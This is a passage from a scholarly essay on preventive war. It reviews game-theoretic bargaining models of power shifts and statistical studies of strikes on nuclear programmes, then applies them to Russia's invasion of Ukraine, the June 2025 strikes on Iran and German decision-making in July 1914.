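The 2012 model also revives an old idea that Fearon had seemed to rule out, that a state may start a preventive war because it fears being attacked later. In Fearon's model power only ever moves towards A, and a state that is getting stronger has no reason to rush into war, so the declining state fears a bad peace rather than a later attack. In Bas and Coe's model both states may get the weapon. The first to have it knows that its lead may be temporary, so it may want to attack before the other catches up. A state without the weapon can foresee this and may attack before either side has it.

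Bas and Coe illustrate their model with the Musket Wars, fought among Maori tribes in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. Tribes obtained guns when European ships happened to land nearby to trade, so which tribes got them first was roughly random. In the first phase, tribes with new muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none, and Bas and Coe argue that their motive was preventive. They also apply the model to the Soviet bomb and to the 1967 war between Israel and Egypt. The model predicts that Egypt's fear of the Israeli nuclear programme should have contributed to that war. Some historians have argued that it did, though this is controversial. The three cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Bas and Coe chose them for the spread of a new weapon.

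### Bargaining over power itself

If B fears A's future strength, A could offer to give some of it up, but none of the models so far include this option. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states would go to war over a shift in power when they could negotiate about the shift itself. Fearon had mentioned this possibility but had not worked it out.

Chadefaux's model has two periods. In each, one state proposes how to divide a territory and military resources, and the other accepts or fights. The military resources matter only because a state's share determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. He proves that war never occurs in this model, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state does not have to promise restraint, because it hands over or destroys weapons now and will be too weak to demand more in the next period.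 He concludes that a foreseen shift in power between two states is not enough to explain a war, and that the explanation must also include the reason they could not bargain over the shift.

Chadefaux gives examples of bargains that limit shifts in power. Choiseul, who ran French foreign policy in the eighteenth century, kept the French navy at two thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking an attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets. The US Navy was on course to overtake the Royal Navy, and by Chadefaux's account carrying out the treaty involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential for war, under a common authority.

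These cases show that states bargain over the sources of power, but it is much less clear that they avoided a war by doing so. Chadefaux quotes officials of the 1920s who thought a war between Britain and the United States conceivable, but that does not show that war was likely. The naval treaty also failed to last. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and in 1941 it attacked the American fleet.

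#### What puts the danger back

A state cannot hand over some kinds of strength, such as training, morale and knowledge. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such things mostly multiply the effect of material forces. A state with excellent officers can still make itself weaker by giving up enough tanks. His answer works less well if the state can use its knowledge to rebuild what it gave up.

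Weapons may also be indivisible. A state's first nuclear weapon changes its position all at once, and there may be no compromise that satisfies both sides. If A gives up the weapon, A may become the side that has to fear a later shift in power, and if A keeps it, B may attack.

Most sources of power are also useful for other things, so a country that slowed its economy to reassure its neighbours would be poorer as well as weaker. Chadefaux doubts that China, for example, would agree to this. When the disputed benefit is a source of power, his result holds if both states value the future equally but can fail if they don't, because a patient declining state demands large concessions now to protect its later position and an impatient rising state refuses to make them. He suggests that the most dangerous pairing might be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, assuming autocrats are more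 patient, but he warns that nobody can observe discount factors directly.

If A disarms to satisfy B, it also becomes weaker against other countries. The more neighbours A has, the more it loses by disarming, and the loss can be large enough that A prefers to fight B. Chadefaux leaves alliances out of this part of his argument. *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021) models how three states form alliances, bargain and fight. It finds that allies can limit how powerful their alliance becomes, or how quickly they put it into effect, to avoid provoking a shared enemy. Where no such bargain is possible, the motive for preventive war remains, but the paper finds that the conditions that make such a war most attractive also make it unlikely to happen.

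Domestic politics can also prevent a bargain. In 1930 a gunman tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he agreed to another naval treaty, which many on the right and in the army regarded as treason. A government also cannot guarantee that its successors will keep to a disarmament schedule.

The main obstacle for weapons programmes is probably verification. Chadefaux assumes that each side can see what the other has. Bas and Coe assume that the two sides cannot monitor each other well enough to enforce an arms agreement, which is partly why wars occur in their model. They also consider whether A could compensate B with territory or other resources. If A does this before it has the weapon, B becomes stronger now but still expects to lose power when the weapon arrives, so it will ask for more. For a very important weapon, these concessions would soon threaten A's existence.

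In later work on deals to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that a deal is possible only if there would be damaging conflict without one. A deal is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and usually impossible in between. A late deal is more generous to the state with the programme, and its enforcement relies on the threat of immediate attack rather than on sanctions. A state that expects the better offer later will turn down an early deal and continue its programme.

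### When an attack only buys time

The models must also explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev found Fearon's explanation incomplete on this point. If a commitment problem supposedly caused the war but remains when the two sides make peace, they could have made that peace without fighting, so something else must have caused the war. Most wars end less decisively than the one in Fearon's model. By Leventoğlu and Slantchev's count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory.

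In their own model, war is a series of battles, and the two sides can make peace before any of them. The commitment problem arises because a state that attacks after the other has stopped fighting might win outright at little risk. To deter this, each side must threaten a long and destructive war in response, but the threat is hard to believe because both know they would rather settle at the first chance. So they keep fighting. Each battle destroys resources, which leaves less to gain from a surprise attack, until a weaker threat is enough to deter one.

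In their numerical example, each side starts with 30 and they fight over a prize worth 12. Each side loses 1 in every battle, and each battle carries an 18 per cent chance that one of them collapses. If neither collapses, they settle after twelve battles with 24 each. Either could have conceded the prize at the start and kept 30, but fighting was still rational because at the outset it was worth about 31 to each side on average. The chance that both survive twelve battles is only about 9 per cent, so most wars in this example end in collapse, which does not fit well with the 67 negotiated endings. The numbers are only an illustration, and others would give shorter wars.

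Leventoğlu and Slantchev think the lesson also applies to other kinds of commitment problem. For preventive war, it means the attack has to stop or reduce the rival's rise. An occupation that replaces the rival's government might do this, and on that view it makes sense that the United States invaded Iraq instead of bombing a few sites. An air strike on a weapons programme usually leaves the scientists, the money and the motive in place.

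A strike like that can still be worth making if B loses little by it. In the running example, B gets 0.4 of the benefit each year while A is weak and 0.1 after A has its weapon. A strike that delays the weapon by two years is worth about 0.5 to B, or half of one year's benefit. A five-year delay is worth 1.1, and a permanent one 2.7. B can strike again when the delay runs out, as Bas and Coe note in passing, but each strike gains the same delay for the same loss, so repetition does not make strikes worthwhile if a single one is not. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, a long war brings peace by destroying the two sides' wealth, but a brief strike destroys too little to do this.

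Delaying A's programme is worth more to B if something else will change in the meantime, for example if B gets the weapon too or A's government falls. But A may also respond to the attack by hiding its next programme, which returns both states to the situation in which B attacks on suspicion.

### Where the models disagree

All these models assume that no outside power can enforce a bargain, but they differ in what else is necessary for war to occur.

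| Model | What shifts power | What leads to war | What keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krainin | Long growth that nobody can stop | Losses add up to more than the rising state can pay for on the way | A smaller rise, or a costlier war |
| Debs and Monteiro | A decision to arm | The rival cannot see the decision | Clear sight and a believable threat |
| Bas and Coe | Chance success in getting a weapon | The shift is likely, large and durable | A low chance of early success |
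| Chadefaux | Resources the states can trade | Something prevents the trade | Giving up strength in advance |
| Leventoğlu and Slantchev | Surprise attack | Threats of long resistance are not believable | Believable threats, or exhaustion |

The models differ most on the role of information. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a clear view of the rival prevents war because the rival can stop arming. In Fearon's and Krainin's models, both states have full information and fight because they can see the coming shift in power. The results differ because A, the rising state, can choose not to rise only in Debs and Monteiro's model, and information about A helps B, the declining state, only if A has that choice.

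The models also differ on how the size of the shift affects the risk of war. A larger shift makes war more likely in Fearon's model and in Bas and Coe's. In Chadefaux's model, size makes no difference as long as the states can trade whatever produces the shift. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of preventive war deters a large shift if B can see it coming, but a large shift is the kind most likely to lead to war if B cannot.

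If Chadefaux or Debs and Monteiro are right, many of the most dangerous shifts never take place, because a state that foresees the reaction gives up the weapon or never starts to build it. Chadefaux notes that his own evidence misses such cases, since rulers who decide against a fleet or a conquest leave no treaty behind. This also makes it hard to count how often rising powers provoke wars, because the historical record contains only the shifts that nobody managed to deter or bargain away.

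## Statistical studies and recent wars

In the models, a declining state goes to war because of its expectations, which no dataset records. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* traces the preventive motive to leaders' perceptions of how fast their military power is declining, how far behind they will fall, and how likely a later war is. Historians can look for these beliefs in letters and minutes, but statisticians comparing many pairs of states need a proxy for them.

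The change in power that actually took place is a poor measure of the change a state expected. If a state attacks to stop its rival's rise and succeeds, the figures for later years will show no shift.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' power and used it to estimate each state's expected chance of winning a later war. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning rises, another state is more likely to start a war against it.

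The theory predicts this pattern. But Bell and Johnson's forecast may differ from what leaders expected at the time. Leaders may have missed a shift that the model predicts, or feared one that was not coming, as American leaders did with Iraq in 2003. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a state that expects an attack has good reason to build up its forces.

### Nuclear programmes as foreseen shifts

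Another approach is to collect cases in which the other side almost certainly noticed the coming shift in power. Schub, in *Unfair Fights*, did this mainly with nuclear programmes. An early poster version of his study covers 113 episodes in which a state's rival had a nuclear programme and 16 in which a major power's capabilities were shifting.

Schub argues that the effect of a power shift depends on how strong the two sides are before it. A war against a weak state costs less than one against a strong state, and cautious leaders will accept more decline before gambling on an even fight than before starting a war they are almost sure to win. In the running example, B fights if A's chance of winning will rise from 50 to about 57 per cent. If A instead starts at 10 per cent, and fighting so weak a rival costs B 0.2 rather than 1, a rise of less than two percentage points is enough. The war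 costs less, and B could already expect to win nearly everything by fighting, so A has little extra to offer it for staying at peace.

Schub's data support this argument. He measured relative strength by military spending and compared a fairly even pair, Egypt and Iraq, with a very uneven one, the United States and Iraq. Moving from the even pair to the uneven one raises the probability of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16 per cent. He concludes that the declining power has most reason to attack when its rival is weak, and that a challenger approaching parity with a leading power is less dangerous than scholars have long assumed. He kept this conclusion in the version published in 2017.

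Schub's data include only episodes with an expected shift in power, so his result concerns which shifts lead to conflict, not how much more dangerous a shift is than no shift. He applies his conclusion to the United States and China, but most of his evidence comes from nuclear programmes, and only 16 of his cases are shifts among major powers.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that attacks were more likely when the two states had already fought each other, and when the attacker thought the other might use the bomb or become more aggressive once it had one.

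The coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), which is not a probability. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict clearly matters, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. In 2020, other researchers reran the original code on the original data and got the same coefficient. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the result on new cases.

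In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Fuhrmann's later *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several cases that appear to show the opposite. President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, and the Clinton administration considered attacking North Korea's in 1994. Both held back partly because they thought the military costs were too high. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Indian officials had worried about condemnation abroad.

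The difference may arise because the dataset includes plans that governments dropped. A government may be frightened enough to plan an attack but not carry it out because it expects retaliation. A study that counts the plan as evidence of willingness to attack will understate how much the prospect of retaliation deters governments.

Most of the attacks also took place in wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies bombed a heavy water plant in Norway during the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were the clearest attacks outside an ongoing war, and neither led to a war.

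### The cases that never happened

The most serious problem with all these studies is that they miss the programmes that were deterred by fear of an attack. Debs and Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* predicts such deterrence.

Suppose 100 states want nuclear weapons, and 40 of them have rivals that would attack to prevent it. If 35 of those 40 foresee the attack and never start a programme, the record will contain 65 programmes and five attacks. A researcher would estimate the risk of attack at about 8 per cent, although it would have been 40 per cent if all 100 had started programmes. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Schub warns that his own episodes are not a random sample either.

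Power shifts between great powers are also rare. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid shifts caused by economic growth as "exceedingly rare". Statistical methods can't show much with so few cases, so most arguments about these shifts rely on close study of particular wars.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The theory is about changes in what each side could win by fighting, so it can apply to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 even though Russia was much stronger than Ukraine. Western countries had been training and arming Ukraine's forces since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and if Ukraine joined NATO, Russia would face an alliance whose members promise to defend one another.

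Smith (2024), in *Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, argues that an expected shift in power helps explain Ukraine's decisions before the invasion as well as Russia's. Ukraine also had reason to distrust Russia's promises, since any concession might have left it less able to resist the next demand. Smith thinks this explanation also exposes flaws in the argument that NATO provoked the war. D'Anieri (2023) sees the same commitment problem in the failure of the Minsk agreements, which were meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine after 2014. Neither side could credibly commit to keeping its promises. He considers outside guarantees essential to a settlement, but points out that the guarantors' own promises may not be credible.

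Posen (2025), in *Putin's Preventive War*, gives the most detailed case that Russia had a preventive motive for invading Ukraine. He finds each of the conditions the theory predicts: a real prospect that Ukraine would join NATO, alarm about this across the Russian establishment and not only in Putin, military grounds for the alarm, diplomatic attempts to prevent membership, and a closing window for action. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, said Putin thought force would only become harder to use with time.

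Posen says he takes the theory as valid and uses it to make sense of incomplete facts. He does not present this as a test of the theory, and he adds that the theory cannot explain why the war began exactly when it did.

Goldgeier and Taylor (2025), in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War*, reject his interpretation. They argue that Putin believed Ukraine belonged under Russian control and invaded after everything else he tried had failed. In 2008 France and Germany had blocked a formal plan for Ukraine to join NATO, no American president had pushed for one since, and German chancellor Olaf Scholz told Putin shortly before the invasion that Ukraine would not join in the next thirty years. They also see little evidence that Putin feared a NATO attack, since Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons.

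Posen responded to the point about membership on International Security's podcast, saying that NATO had already done nearly everything with Ukraine that a formal plan would have involved, so admitting it could have been "an afternoon's work". He also doubts that nationalism alone explains the invasion, because a permanent longing for Ukraine should have led Russia to act whenever conditions were favourable, including in 2014. Goldgeier, Taylor and Posen continued the argument in their 2026 *Correspondence*.

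The two explanations overlap more than this exchange suggests. If Putin wanted to control Ukraine for imperial reasons and saw his chance slipping away, he had a preventive motive in Fearon's sense, which does not require fear of an attack. Showing that he did not fear a NATO invasion therefore does little to weaken the commitment explanation. Evidence that Ukraine was not growing stronger, or that Putin did not think it was, would weaken it much more. Goldgeier and Taylor's evidence about membership is of this kind, but they do not deny that Western training was improving Ukraine's army.

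There is also strong evidence of an information problem. Both sides of this debate think Putin expected a quick and easy victory. Had he known how heavy Russia's losses would be, he might have preferred a worse bargain later to war, however much he feared Ukraine's growing strength.

Rosa and Benati (2025), in *The Alliance Dilemma and the Onset of War*, emphasize this kind of uncertainty, particularly over whether the West would help Ukraine. They also argue that the dispute had become indivisible, because Russia wanted to replace Ukraine's government and Ukraine was fighting to survive. They rank the preferences of Russia, Ukraine and the West and work out how each would act. In their model, Ukraine gives way in 2014. The model predicts no certain outcome for 2022, and their illustrative numbers give a two-thirds chance of invasion. They warn against taking the numbers literally, and they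 inferred the rankings partly from what the three sides did, so the model is more useful for organizing an account of the war than for testing one.

Wolford (2024), in *The bargaining framework and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, considers the framework useful for identifying possible causes of a war and ruling some out. He distinguishes explanations in which bargaining fails even though war is costly from those in which peace itself is costly, as in Powell's account of the cost of deterrence. So far, scholars have ruled out few explanations for the war in Ukraine. To weigh the preventive motive against other explanations, they would need records of what Putin and his advisers expected.

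### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could otherwise build a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. Kocher had anticipated a preventive justification much like this one when he wrote that an American war to keep Iran from getting the bomb would be preventive.

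In March the American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In May the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent normally used in weapons. Iran was therefore close to having the material for a bomb, but there was no public proof that it had decided to make one.

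The United States and Iran had been negotiating for two months when Israel attacked, and another round of talks was due two days later. No one can know whether they would have reached a deal that Israel could trust. Israel also had reason to expect to lose little in a war, because in 2024 it had destroyed much of Iran's air defence and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon.

Estimates of what the strikes achieved differed widely. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, called the damage severe but not total and thought Iran could resume enrichment within months. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where the enriched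 uranium was.

Fuhrmann had explained more than a decade earlier why Iran would be a harder target than Iraq or Syria. Iraq and Syria each had a single main facility when Israel bombed them, whereas Iran had several that an attacker would probably need to destroy. A short delay justifies a strike only if the strike's drawbacks are small, and losing track of the uranium adds to them because it becomes harder to decide whether to attack again.

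### How much carries over to nuclear-armed rivals

Nearly all these attacks hit states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps left nuclear-armed targets out of their data, and Fuhrmann's survey contains few attempts against them. Some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, but neither country attacked. The closest case was in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the Gulf War and missed.

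Applying Schub's 16 per cent, or any other rate from these studies, to the United States and China would therefore be a mistake. In any war, a rival with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, can inflict damage far greater than the value of the disputed stake. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* adds that a state can deter an attack without threatening deliberate nuclear retaliation, because any conventional war between nuclear powers could escalate by accident. Park argues in *Nuclear Opportunism* that the nuclear balance between the states backing each side similarly kept the wars of 2025 in Ukraine and Iran from spreading, but still allowed heavy conventional fighting.

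A limited conventional strike on a nuclear-armed rival is still conceivable. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), a state can use conventional force to pressure an opponent in a nuclear crisis if it has an option that works without provoking escalation and its second-strike capability makes a nuclear reply irrational. Two equal rivals might both have a second-strike capability. For one of them to use such a strike preventively, the other's new source of power would have to depend on a few sites that conventional weapons could destroy, and the attacker would have to be confident that its rival would not treat the loss of those sites as a threat to its survival.

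## Germany's fear of Russian power in July 1914

Defeat and revolution opened the German, Austrian and Russian archives early, so scholars can use telegrams, memoranda, letters and diaries to study what governments expected in July 1914. Historians have argued over these documents ever since. German leaders often wrote and talked about Russia's growing strength in the two years before the war, but it is harder to establish how far fear of that strength explains their decision to risk war.

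The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, its only important ally, in action against Serbia. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilization on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and its invasion of Belgium the next day brought Britain into the war.

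### What German leaders expected by 1917

Russia's army was weak for several years after Japan defeated it in 1905, but it recovered faster than Berlin had expected. In 1913 the Russian government drew up a plan called the Great Programme, which became law in the summer of 1914 and was meant to add about 480,000 men to the peacetime army by 1917. France, Russia's ally since the 1890s, agreed to lend Russia up to 500 million francs a year for five years to build railways, on condition that some of the new lines served military needs.

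| | 1914 | Planned for 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's peacetime army | about 1.3 million | about 1.8 million |
| Trains Russia could send west each day | about 360 | about 560 |
| Days needed to assemble most of the army | about 30 | about 18 |

Germany had about 800,000 men in its peacetime army after an expansion in 1913, Austria-Hungary about 450,000 and France somewhat over 700,000. On these rough figures, Russia and France together outnumbered Germany and Austria-Hungary by 1.6 to 1, and by 1917 they would outnumber them by 2 to 1. Peacetime numbers are a poor guide to fighting power because every army would call up reservists. The German General Staff worried more about timing.

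Germany's plan for a war on two fronts, named after the former chief of its General Staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, was to attack France first. Seven of Germany's eight field armies would go west and beat France in about six weeks, while the eighth and the Austrians held off the Russians. Moran (2002), in *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914*, traces Germany's interest in preventive war to this timetable. If Russia needed 30 days to assemble its army, the Germans in the east would face its full strength for about 12 days before help could arrive from France. If it needed only 18, they would face it for more than three weeks. Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, thought that in two or three years Russia's railways would be good enough to defeat the plan.

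German officers also saw temporary advantages in 1914. According to Lambi's *Epilogue*, they thought the Russian army lacked confidence, that the change from two to three years' service had disrupted French training, and that German howitzers and rifles were superior. But Russia moved faster than they expected. Russian troops invaded East Prussia in force on 17 August, before their army had fully assembled, and Moltke sent two corps east from the campaign in France.

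### The conference of 8 December 1912

The first document usually cited is a diary entry by Georg Alexander von Müller, chief of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, written during the First Balkan War, in which Serbia and its allies drove the Ottoman Empire out of most of its European territory. It describes a meeting that day to which Kaiser Wilhelm II had summoned Moltke and three admirals. The German ambassador in London had reported a warning from Richard Haldane, a British minister, that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it.

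According to Müller's account in *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, the Kaiser said that Austria-Hungary must deal firmly with the Serbs and that war would be unavoidable if Russia supported them. Moltke considered war inevitable and wanted it "the sooner, the better", though he thought the government should first make a war against Russia more popular. Admiral Tirpitz, who had built up the fleet, wanted to wait a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, while the army's position would get worse because Germany's opponents had more money and could arm faster. Müller concluded that the meeting had produced "almost no results".

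Few historians doubt that Müller recorded the conversation faithfully, since he was present and was not writing for publication, but they disagree about what it meant. John Röhl, who did most to make the entry famous, writes in *Dress rehearsal in December* that few documents on imperial Germany have caused such a stir or so much puzzlement. He and Fritz Fischer saw the meeting as evidence that Germany's leaders postponed a war they already intended. The year and a half's delay that Tirpitz wanted would have ended in the summer of 1914, when engineers finished widening the Kiel Canal for Germany's largest battleships.

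But the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was not at the meeting, and over the following months he worked with Britain to stop the Balkan fighting from spreading. Müller also complained that Moltke wanted war soon but did not draw the obvious conclusion that Germany should give Russia or France an ultimatum. The first printed edition of the diary left out this complaint. The German text, *Der „Kriegsrat“ (Dezember 1912)*, differs slightly from the published English version. In the German, Müller wanted an ultimatum that would start the war with right on Germany's side, while in the English the ultimatum would put the blame on its opponents. Both versions suggest that he had wanted a decision and had not got one. The entry is good evidence of Moltke's reasoning in 1912, but it does little to show that Germany had a plan for war.

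Two months later Moltke advised his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, against a showdown with Serbia, because Germany would struggle to find "an effective slogan" for a major war.

### Moltke in the spring of 1914

Moltke had become more urgent by 12 May 1914, when he met Conrad at the Bohemian spa of Carlsbad. According to Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, a text by the historian, Moltke told Conrad that waiting any longer would reduce their chances because Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower. He also complained, according to Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*, that German officials were hoping for a promise of neutrality that Britain would never give.

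Soon after meeting Conrad, Moltke spoke to Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the Foreign Office. Mental Floss dates the conversation to a week after that meeting, and Ferguson to a few weeks after. Moltke said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, that he did not know how Germany would cope then, and that there was "no alternative to waging a preventive war". According to Austria-Forum's *The First World War*, he urged Jagow to seize any opportunity to begin one.

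Both accounts come from men who heard Moltke make the argument, and both appeared after the war. Conrad published his in memoirs in the 1920s. He had often pressed for war against Serbia, so he had reason to show that Moltke agreed with him. Jagow, a civilian defending his own record, wrote that he had refused, partly because Germany's economic position was improving. The two men had different interests but remembered nearly the same argument, which also matches what Müller wrote down in 1912. Moltke's deputy, Georg von Waldersee, made the case before the war, in a memorandum of May 1914. He saw no reason to expect an attack on Germany soon, but he thought a quick victory was still likely and soon would not be.

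Moltke was also asking for more soldiers. Wiser Today (2007), a blog post on Fischer's work, describes a memorandum in which he demanded that Germany call up every fit man from October 1914, or October 1915 at the latest, because Russia would have a larger and modernized army by 1917. He wrote that the next war would decide whether the German people would "be or not be". The memorandum's editor, a retired colonel, argued that a general who was asking for recruits years ahead could not have been planning a war in the summer of 1914. This is a fair point against the idea of a fixed date, but Moltke could have wanted both a preventive war and a larger army, since each was a possible response to the Russian growth he forecast. He could not order either by himself.

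### The assurance to Austria-Hungary

At the end of June, the German ambassador in Vienna reported that he was advising the Austrians against hasty steps. The Kaiser wrote "Now or never!" in the margin of the report. On 5 July he received the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, Ladislaus von Szögyény, at Potsdam and told him that Germany would stand by Austria-Hungary even if Russia intervened, and that Austria-Hungary should act soon. Bethmann confirmed this the next day. Historians call the promise the "blank cheque".

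Szögyény telegraphed his account to Vienna on both days, so hindsight did not shape it. He reported that the Kaiser thought Russia was not ready for war and would think hard before starting one, and that the Kaiser would regret it if Austria-Hungary let such a favourable moment pass. German leaders used two arguments from Russian weakness, often together. Russia might stay out and let Austria-Hungary crush Serbia, and if it did fight, the war would come at a better time for Germany than 1917.

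Jagow wrote to the ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, on 18 July that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by weight of numbers, with its Baltic fleet and strategic railways complete. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not run away if the fight came. This letter is better evidence that the fear of 1917 had reached the Foreign Office than anything the generals said. Jagow was explaining government policy privately to a sceptical colleague during the crisis, and he was a civilian who by his own account had rejected Moltke's proposal that spring.

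### Riezler's diary

Bethmann's papers do not survive. The historian Afflerbach points out that the only source on the chancellor's thinking is therefore the notes of Kurt Riezler, his young secretary and adviser. In entries from early July about evenings at Bethmann's country estate, Riezler records him saying that the future belongs to Russia, which "grows and grows". On 8 July Riezler wrote that if war did not come, because the tsar did not want it or France advised peace, Germany would have a chance to break up the Entente of France, Russia and Britain.

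Riezler had not meant his diary to be published. According to *Weltherrschaft durch Hegemonie* (1972), the historian Karl Dietrich Erdmann persuaded Riezler's daughter to release the manuscripts against the original terms of the will, and he published them in 1972. According to the Leo Baeck Institute's *Meine liebe Käthe*, Fischer accused Erdmann of editing selectively to put Germany in a better light, and it then emerged that Riezler's brother had destroyed the pre-war volumes after Riezler's death and that Riezler had probably rewritten the key entries for July 1914 himself.

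Sösemann (2016), in *Riezler, Kurt*, says that the original diary entries for the crisis are lost and their authenticity is open to dispute. He had raised this in 1983, and Erdmann defended his edition in the same journal volume. Sösemann still thinks the reworked entries give valuable insight into Bethmann's mind. That seems right, but only if we allow for how Riezler would have wanted to change them. After a lost war, a loyal secretary had a motive to show his chief as a worried man trapped by Russian power, and less motive to invent a plan to split the Entente. The diary's account of the fear of Russia therefore most needs support from other sources.

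Riezler's letters to his fiancée, which Guenther Roth and Röhl published in 2016, give this account some support but also complicate it. On 22 August 1914 he wrote to her that "the war was not wanted, but still calculated" and had broken out at the most opportune moment. This letter is more trustworthy than his diary because he could not yet have known how the war would end. In 1930 he told the journalist Theodor Wolff that Germany had played a risky game out of fear, and had perhaps thought the risk smaller than it was because it underestimated Russia's willingness to fight.

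In a book published under a pseudonym before the war, Riezler warned that a government that bluffed too far might be unable to retreat even when retreat was sensible, because of its own ambitions or the anger of nationalists at home. Sösemann thinks Bethmann's policy in July closely resembled the strategy of bluff Riezler had described.

### The last days of July

Late on 29 July, Bethmann made Britain an offer through its ambassador, Edward Goschen. If Britain stayed neutral, Germany would take no French territory in Europe, and it would respect Belgium's borders after the war as long as Belgium had not sided against Germany. He would not promise the same for French colonies. Goschen reported the conversation to London that night, and nobody seriously disputes his account.

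The bid shows that Bethmann was by then preparing for war with France, but not that he had wanted one from the start. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, refused it the next day. He argued that Germany could leave France all its European territory and still crush it so thoroughly that it would no longer be a great power and would have to follow German policy. Grey was worried about the power Germany would have after a victory, which a promise about borders would not limit. His reasoning is the same as in the bargaining models, with Britain as the state that expects to lose relative power.

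A few hours after making the offer, Bethmann learned of Grey's warning to Lichnowsky that Britain would probably not stand aside. Early that morning he telegraphed Vienna, urging the Austrians to accept mediation and saying that Germany would not let them drag it lightly into a world war.

On the same day Moltke sent Bethmann a memorandum, published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, in which he blamed Serbia for more than five years of tension in Europe and pressed for mobilization. He was now thinking in days instead of years, because each day that Russia prepared and Germany did not would shrink Germany's head start. This preemptive motive added to the older preventive one. While Bethmann was urging Austria-Hungary to show restraint, Moltke advised Conrad to mobilize against Russia at once, and the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister reportedly asked who was in charge in Berlin.

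### Bethmann's admission

After losing office in July 1917, Bethmann told Conrad Haussmann, a liberal member of parliament, that the war had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war. He said that war had been hanging over Germany and would have come two years later in a more dangerous form, and that the soldiers had told him Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. Levy and the historian William Mulligan date the remark to 1918, while Sösemann dates it to 1919.

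Bethmann's admission contradicted his government's public claim that Russia had attacked, and people seldom invent confessions against their own side. But it also shifted responsibility to the generals, which Bethmann had a motive to do by then. The only record of it is Haussmann's note of a private conversation. Jagow's letter of 18 July 1914 gives nearly the same reasoning, so the case for a preventive motive does not depend on Haussmann.

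### What the men themselves had at stake

Bethmann was unusually pessimistic that summer. His wife had died in May, and he reportedly saw little point in planting trees on his estate because the Russians would be there in a few years. He also expected to gain little from a war, personally or politically. In June he told a Bavarian diplomat that some conservatives hoped a war would strengthen the old order at home, but that he thought a world war would strengthen the socialists and topple many thrones.

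Wilhelm cared about his reputation for courage. Nationalists had mocked him for backing down in earlier crises, and on 6 July he assured the industrialist Gustav Krupp several times that he would not give way again. But he wavered. On 28 July, after reading Serbia's conciliatory reply to the ultimatum, he wrote that every reason for war had gone. On 1 August, after a misleading report that Britain might keep France neutral, he wanted to send the whole army east. Moltke told him that changing the deployment was impossible, and was badly shaken when the Kaiser overruled him for a few hours.

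Moltke was the most consistent of the three. He doubted his own abilities and was in poor health. He believed war was coming whatever he did, so the date seemed to be the only thing he could still choose.

### Four readings of the same documents

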